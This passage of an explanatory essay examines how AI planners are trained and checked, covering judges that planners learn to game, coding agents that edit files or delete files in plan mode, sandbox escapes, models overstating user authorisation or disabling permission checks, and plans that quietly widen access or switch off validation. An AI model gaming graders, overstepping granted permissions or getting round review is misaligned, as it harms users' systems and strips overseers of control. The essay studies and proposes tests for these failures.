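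Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better results reflects readers' predictions, the same kind of judgement that the training imitated. It shows that advance evaluation can produce plans that informed readers prefer, but it is only indirect evidence that those plans would work.

Goel and colleagues also saw the planner begin to exploit its judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the weaker judge's scores. On cost and effort, the weaker judge's scores rose steadily while the stronger judge's fell, and the human experts agreed with the stronger judge that the plans had become too complicated. The researchers therefore used the version of the planner from step 100. They point out that a developer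 training the strongest available model has no stronger judge to check against and would need human experts instead.

These mistakes are easier to catch than those of outcome grading, because a reader can see the padding. A reader can also see the two-test form, but not why it was rewarded.

### How good the judges are

When plans are graded in advance, a planner learns to produce plans that its judge rates highly, so the judge's ability limits what the planner can learn. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well judges evaluate AI safety research proposals.

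Baig and colleagues had a Claude model write the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards on judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues kept only those judgements, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

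The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two others among the strongest on general tests, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Models seemed to give too much weight to how closely a proposal fitted its question.

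A commenter on an online discussion of *TASTE* thought that both sides had too little chance to do well, since the human experts seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little reasoning and no web search. The commenter may be right, but a developer who needs millions of plans graded is also likely to limit the time and computation spent on each judgement.

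What 60% means for training depends on why the judge is wrong. If its errors are random, training still works but takes longer. The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two kinds of proposal is better is roughly proportional to

c(1 − c) / (c − ½)²,

where c is the chance that a single comparison is right. This comes to 24 for a judge who is right 60% of the time and about 2.4 for one who is right 77% of the time, so the weaker judge needs about ten times as many comparisons. If the errors are systematic, more comparisons don't help. A judge that always overrates proposals that restate the question will teach the planner to restate the question, and will do so more thoroughly the longer training continues.

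Strong models may also be better at pleasing judges than at judging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. Turner expected grading to fail when a planner can predict its judge's mistakes better than the judge can avoid them.

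The labels in TASTE are also opinions. Nobody ran the proposed studies, so a model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have been right. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead judged proposals against later research. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That standard favours whatever researchers chose to do, which isn't always what would have worked best.

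### Safer, weaker, or both

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback, which they illustrate with move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because it was trained on who won. A judge scoring each move in advance would probably have given it a low score, so it would have been difficult, if not impossible, to teach with MONA. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

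Go is an unusual case, though, because nobody can fake a win. In the coding experiment the score was easy to fake, and MONA did better by the standard that mattered. Systems trained with advance evaluation nearly always earn less of the measured reward, but whether their plans are worse depends on how closely that reward matches what people want.

Evidence from automated research supports both grading by results and grading by judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Claude agents that proposed training methods to reduce faults such as deception in AI models, tested each method on public benchmarks, and built on whatever worked. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on tests that the agents hadn't used. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider selection by results safer than selection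 by judgement in this case, because benchmarks are used to determine whether a fix works, so a fallible reviewer can't approve a bad one by mistake.

In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine learning experiments and saw the result of each before choosing the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with a computing budget 2.3 times smaller, though the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In TASTE, models had to judge proposals without any results and did barely better than guessing. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also concerns how models use results while they work, not the effects of training on results. But it gives developers a reason to prefer grading by results where they can get them quickly.

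Developers can grade a catheter design by its results, because a laboratory can count the bacteria on a tube and the design can't change how the laboratory counts. The infection plan's score depends on the conduct of the same people who read the plan, so grading it by outcomes is slower and easier to corrupt. A specialist reading the plan knows a good deal about hospitals, so training on her judgement instead of on results sacrifices less performance than it would in Go.

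### Results that return by another route

Even if developers never train planners on results, the market can select planners by results. Suppose twenty companies train planners by advance evaluation, and each hospital renews its contract with the company whose planner produced the lowest infection rate. Companies whose planners do badly leave the market or copy the winner. Measured in Wentworth's bits, picking one planner out of twenty applies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of selection each year. Training on thousands of graded plans can apply far more, but market selection adds up over the years and acts on each company's whole method, including how it chooses its judges.

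A hospital can evaluate its planner with a random comparison of wards, but this measures real benefit only if the plan can't affect how infections are counted. If one planner recommends the two-test form and nobody notices, it will win the comparison on the recorded figures, and its rivals will recommend the form the next year too. The hospital could have someone from outside the wards count infections the same way under every plan.

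Results can also affect the grades through the judge. Developers will want to improve the judge, and the obvious method is to train an AI judge on past plans and the infection rates that followed. Such a judge learns that plans with the two-test form do well, and gives the form high marks even though the developer would object to the reason. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues expected a betting market to do the same, since traders who spotted the hidden nationality would predict a good score. A human specialist can study the same figures, but she can ask why the form lowers the infection rate before she gives it a higher mark.

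## Plan-only modes of models trained to act

Most planning services in use in 2026 run on general models that developers trained by giving them tools, setting them tasks such as repairing software, and rewarding them when they succeeded. When a customer wants only a plan, the same model is told to stop after planning, which was an early step in most of its training tasks. It may not always stop there, and its habit of finishing tasks may also affect what it puts in the plan.

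Coding tools have the best-documented plan-only modes. Suppose a developer at the hospital wants the infection database to record which type of catheter each patient had. She switches a coding agent to plan mode and describes the change. The agent reads the existing code, asks whether old records need the new field, and writes a page of steps. It shouldn't change anything until she approves the plan.

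### What the switch changes

Switching to plan-only mode changes the instructions that the surrounding software sends to the model, and in some tools it also removes permissions. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) describes what a programmer found inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Entering plan mode added a fairly short prompt that suggested an order of work and forbade edits to anything except a plan file. The software then repeatedly reminded the model that it was in read-only mode. The programmer had expected the tools themselves to become read-only, but the editing tool was still there, and the model used it to write the plan.

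Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a stricter arrangement in which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Anthropic may have added the block since, or the programmer may have missed it, because a tool can stay on the model's list while the software refuses its calls. Commands are harder to handle than edits, since the model often needs to run some to find out how a program behaves. By default, a second model reviews each command during planning and stops the ones it rejects. Neither safeguard applies if the user started the session with the option to turn off all permission checks, so little besides its instructions then keeps the model from making changes.

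OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a read-only mode, which *Agent approvals & security* (OpenAI) recommends for planning without making changes. OpenAI explains elsewhere that Codex can inspect files in this mode but can't edit them. Codex also has a plan mode with its own instructions, under which the model may run commands that don't change the project's files. It must treat a request to carry out the work as a request to plan it, however forcefully the user puts it. Google restricts the planning model in Gemini CLI to a subset of its tools, according to Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*.

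The *Plan Mode* documentation for Cursor, another coding tool, describes a workflow in which the agent researches the code, asks questions and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan before clicking a button to build it. The page doesn't mention any block on the agent editing code before then.

| What holds the model back | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Claude Code in December 2025, as the programmer described it | The model ignores them or loses track of them |
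| A second model that reviews commands | Claude Code's classifier | The reviewer misjudges a command |
| Missing tools or permissions | Codex's read-only mode | The restriction has a gap |

Enforcement protects the hospital's database, but it also makes the model's habits harder to see, because the developer may never learn that the model attempted an edit the software refused. A year without incidents is therefore mainly evidence about the software. The same record in a tool that relies on instructions would be evidence about the model, which would be more useful to a hospital that plans to give that model wider access later.

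### Editing files while planning

Cursor users have reported several cases of the agent changing files in plan mode. In the company forum thread *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a Cursor staff member called this a known issue reported across different models and setups. Another thread, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, includes advice to start a fresh chat because the restriction holds more reliably at the start of a session. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a user complained about Gemini 3 Pro, and staff recommended Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 as more stable.

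The advice about fresh chats suggests that the model lapses in following the instruction to plan, rather than having a standing goal of changing the code. A model with such a goal would have it from the start of a conversation, but a lapse would happen mostly late in a long one, when the instruction is far back. The difference between models suggests that training plays some part, though Cursor may also word its instructions differently for each one. When the instruction fails, the model starts building, as one would expect if training had made building its default.

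The most alarming report is *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, from December 2025. The user had asked for help with some hung processes. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.5 deleted about 70 files from a code repository, killed running programs on two machines and continued after being told not to run anything, mostly while in plan mode. I give this report limited weight because the user had the model write the detailed account of its own behaviour, which is less reliable than a log. Cursor's staff asked for a screenshot and for confirmation that the plan mode indicator was on, but the thread closed without either.

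Some of the other incidents may not involve the model's habits. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, the agent created about 50 files after it received a message, which the user hadn't sent, telling it to implement the plan. The agent was following that instruction, so the fault is probably in the software that produced the message. *Planning-Mode outbreak* contains a complaint that Google's Antigravity began carrying out a plan in its "Planning" mode. Someone replied that the label only means the agent thinks harder before it responds, and that users who want no changes have to say so.

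These reports also show that the failure happens but not how often, because people rarely post about an agent that wrote a plan and stopped as it should. Several of the models involved are a generation or more old.

### Overstepping by models that are allowed to act

The makers' own measurements do include rates, but mostly for models that had permission to act. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They had deliberately weakened the sandbox and left something useful outside it. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

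Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, escaped sandboxes less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside it by up to 96%. This is encouraging for plan-only modes, which state their limit outright. But it doesn't explain Cursor's cases, where the model had been told the limit and edited files anyway.

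Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a less artificial case. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope, and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. A hacking exercise also invites aggressive behaviour, unlike a request for a database plan, so the figure is weak evidence of how the hospital's coding agent would behave.

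In both settings the models were trying to finish what someone had asked them to do, which fits an overreaching task goal better than a standing one. A planner can have an overreaching task goal without any access to the hospital's systems, and that goal would show in the steps the planner writes.

### Plans that ask for more access

Suppose step four of the catheter plan gives the coding agent's account permission to write to the live patient database, and step six turns off a nightly check that rejects incomplete records. Both steps could be sensible, since old records will lack the new field and would fail the check. They also make the rest of the job easier for whoever carries it out. If the agent does, the steps remove two of the hospital's safeguards against the agent.

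A single approval can give the agent much more freedom, even if the plan never mentions permissions. According to Anthropic, a developer using Claude Code can send a finished plan back, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in her place. If she started the session with permission checks disabled, the last option instead lets the agent work with no further prompts.

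There is some direct evidence that models get round checks. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported cases in which the model overstated what the user had authorised, or started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) that Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than an independent aim. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or attempts to evade oversight.

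Even a rate that low can add up, because a long task can take hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly one case in 10,000 and cases occurred independently, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing one. Cases probably cluster in a few difficult sessions, so the true share of affected tasks is likely to be lower. The hospital could still expect to see a case eventually if it used the agent every day.

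In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier also blocks a list of actions by default, such as launching an agent that runs without human approval, approving one's own changes to shared code, disabling automatic checks, and removing tests that guard security. The list includes sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, because the model could use them to change its own permissions. It shows what Anthropic guards against, not how often it happens. The classifier applies the list to commands when they run, so a developer who skims the plan could miss step six and see it blocked only later.

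She can test the plan before then. She asks for it three times with the same code and goal, changing only who will do the work: the agent, a contractor, or nobody, because the plan is for a budget document. Some differences are expected, since a contractor needs more explanation and an agent can't walk over to the server room. But if the access to the live database and the suspended check appear only when the agent will do the work, she has good reason to ask why the contractor doesn't need them.

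### Approval as an obstacle

Plan review is a more serious check than it may look. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many users seem to approve the single requests by reflex. So a planner that had learned to value getting on with the work would gain most from getting its plan past review.

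Evidence that models treat approval this way is thin. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in which the agent started work without waiting for approval. They were more concerned that the model attributed an instruction to implement the plan to the user, who had never written one. If the model invented the instruction, it gave itself permission. But the incident with the 50 files also began with an instruction that nobody had sent, so in both cases the software may have inserted the message and the model may have accurately reported what it received.

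In another coding tool, a user typed an instruction in the box for comments on a draft plan, telling the agent to implement the new feature. The agent took this as permission, wrote the feature and ran the tests. A human contractor might well have read the comment the same way. The system card's cases of overstated authorisation are harder to explain this way, because the model claimed more permission than the user had given.

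Rejected plans would be better evidence, and the companies that run these tools have many of them. Suppose the developer rejects the catheter plan because of step six. If the next version keeps the nightly check and handles the old records separately, the model treated her objection as a requirement, but if it "temporarily suspends validation" in step eight, the objection only changed the wording. Reviewers could compare thousands of rejected plans with their revisions without running an experiment, though they'd have to allow for users who reject plans without saying why.

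### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A forum report from a planning session and a sandbox test of an acting model involve different models, tasks and instructions, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to plan mode. A controlled study would hold the model, task and instructions constant.

A developer would take two versions of one model from its own training runs, one from before reinforcement learning on long tasks and one from after. Each version would do the same tasks in three ways: with permission to act, with only an instruction to plan, and with an instruction to plan plus software that blocks and records every attempted edit. In some tasks, a useful shortcut would require access that the model hadn't been given. The developer would also vary the length of the conversation before the request and who would carry out the plan. Judges who didn't know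 which version wrote each plan would then count the steps that widened access or skipped a check.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After the training, the model attempts edits more often at every conversation length | Training to act left a habit that the instruction doesn't fully suppress |
| Both versions attempt edits only after long conversations | The model loses track of the instruction |
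| Neither attempts edits, but after the training the plans include more access for the model itself | The habit survives in the plans |
| The versions don't differ | The instruction works on these tasks, or the model recognised the test |

The earlier version may also look restrained only because it uses tools too poorly to attempt anything. The runs with permission to act test for this by showing whether it could have made the edits.

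Rare behaviour needs large numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. If the rate of attempted edits were 1% after the training and 0.3% before it, that comes to about 2,100 runs per group. This is affordable for a company that trains such models, but well beyond what a hospital could do with its own requests.

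### Predictors that never learned to act

The experiment compares two versions of a model that developers eventually trained to act. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has proposed leaving out that training. He and his colleagues described the design, called Scientist AI, in 2025, and he founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to build it.

A Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that would explain the data it has seen and gives each a probability. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

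P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose infections fell after the hospital changed its disinfectant. One theory, with a probability of 60%, is that the disinfectant works. The other is that infections always fall in spring. If the hospital orders more of the product, the chance of a further fall is 80% under the first theory and 30% under the second, so the system's answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. Training rewards it for getting such probabilities right, and never for what the hospital does with them.

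Bengio and his colleagues want the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If the supplier's brochure promises a 40% reduction, an imitator learns to write that the product cuts infections by 40%. A Scientist AI would record that the supplier made the claim and look for theories that explain why. A supplier would probably print the claim whether or not the product worked, so the brochure barely changes the 60%.

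They also suggest using the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. It could review the catheter plan by estimating how many wrong records would reach the database while the nightly check was off.

People disagree about whether asking a predictor for plans makes it an agent. In one online debate, a participant thought it was clearly false that acting on an oracle's output makes it as much of an agent as any other system. He argued that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects outputs that bring about a certain result even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to depend on what people will do. An oracle's answers follow a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how readers respond. If readers respond differently, the result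 changes.

The other participant accepted most of this but pointed out that people would ask what code to put into a robot and then put it in. The first agreed that someone could get agency out of an oracle by connecting it to the world in a loop or by asking it for plans, though he found plans much less worrying. The second thought that was plausible but not certain.

I think the argument from truth works well for forecasts and less well for plans. The question "What will the infection rate be in June?" has one true answer, but thousands of plans would cut infections by a third, so choosing one requires some rule other than truth. If the rule is to return the plan most likely to succeed, somebody has built a plan search around the predictor, which supplies the forecasts. The predictor still has no aims, but the search will find plans whose success the predictor overestimates, along with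 plans that really work.

The rule could instead be to return the plan that a good planner would write, which is roughly what a language model does before any further training. A predictor that imitates a planner may then imitate the planner's aims as well. Suppose that 70% of the infection plans in the training text came from hospital staff and 30% from consultants who worked for disinfectant manufacturers. The head of infection control attaches a price list, and price lists appear twice as often in the consultants' plans. The chance that a consultant would have written the plan she is asking for is

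(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 46%.

Nearly half of the plans she gets will therefore favour some manufacturer's products. The predictor reproduces this slant because the slant is part of the text, not because the predictor has a stake in selling disinfectant. A more accurate predictor will reproduce it better, including how carefully a consultant hides it.

The problem gets worse when a user asks for a plan better than any human expert could write. The most likely author of such a plan may be an advanced AI, and the predictor learned what such an author is like from what people have written about advanced AI, much of which describes systems that deceive their makers. Evan Hubinger and others discussed this danger at length in 2023, in a paper on how to use purely predictive models safely. Claude, GPT and Gemini also began as predictors of text, so their later training to act was added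 to whatever aims they had already learned to imitate.

The Scientist AI design offers some protection because the client can ask what would happen if the hospital followed a given plan, rather than what an expert would write. But the plan still has to come from somewhere. If the hospital gets its drafts from a coding model and its forecasts from a predictor, the forecasts can show what would be lost by switching off the nightly check, provided the predictor knows what that check has been catching.
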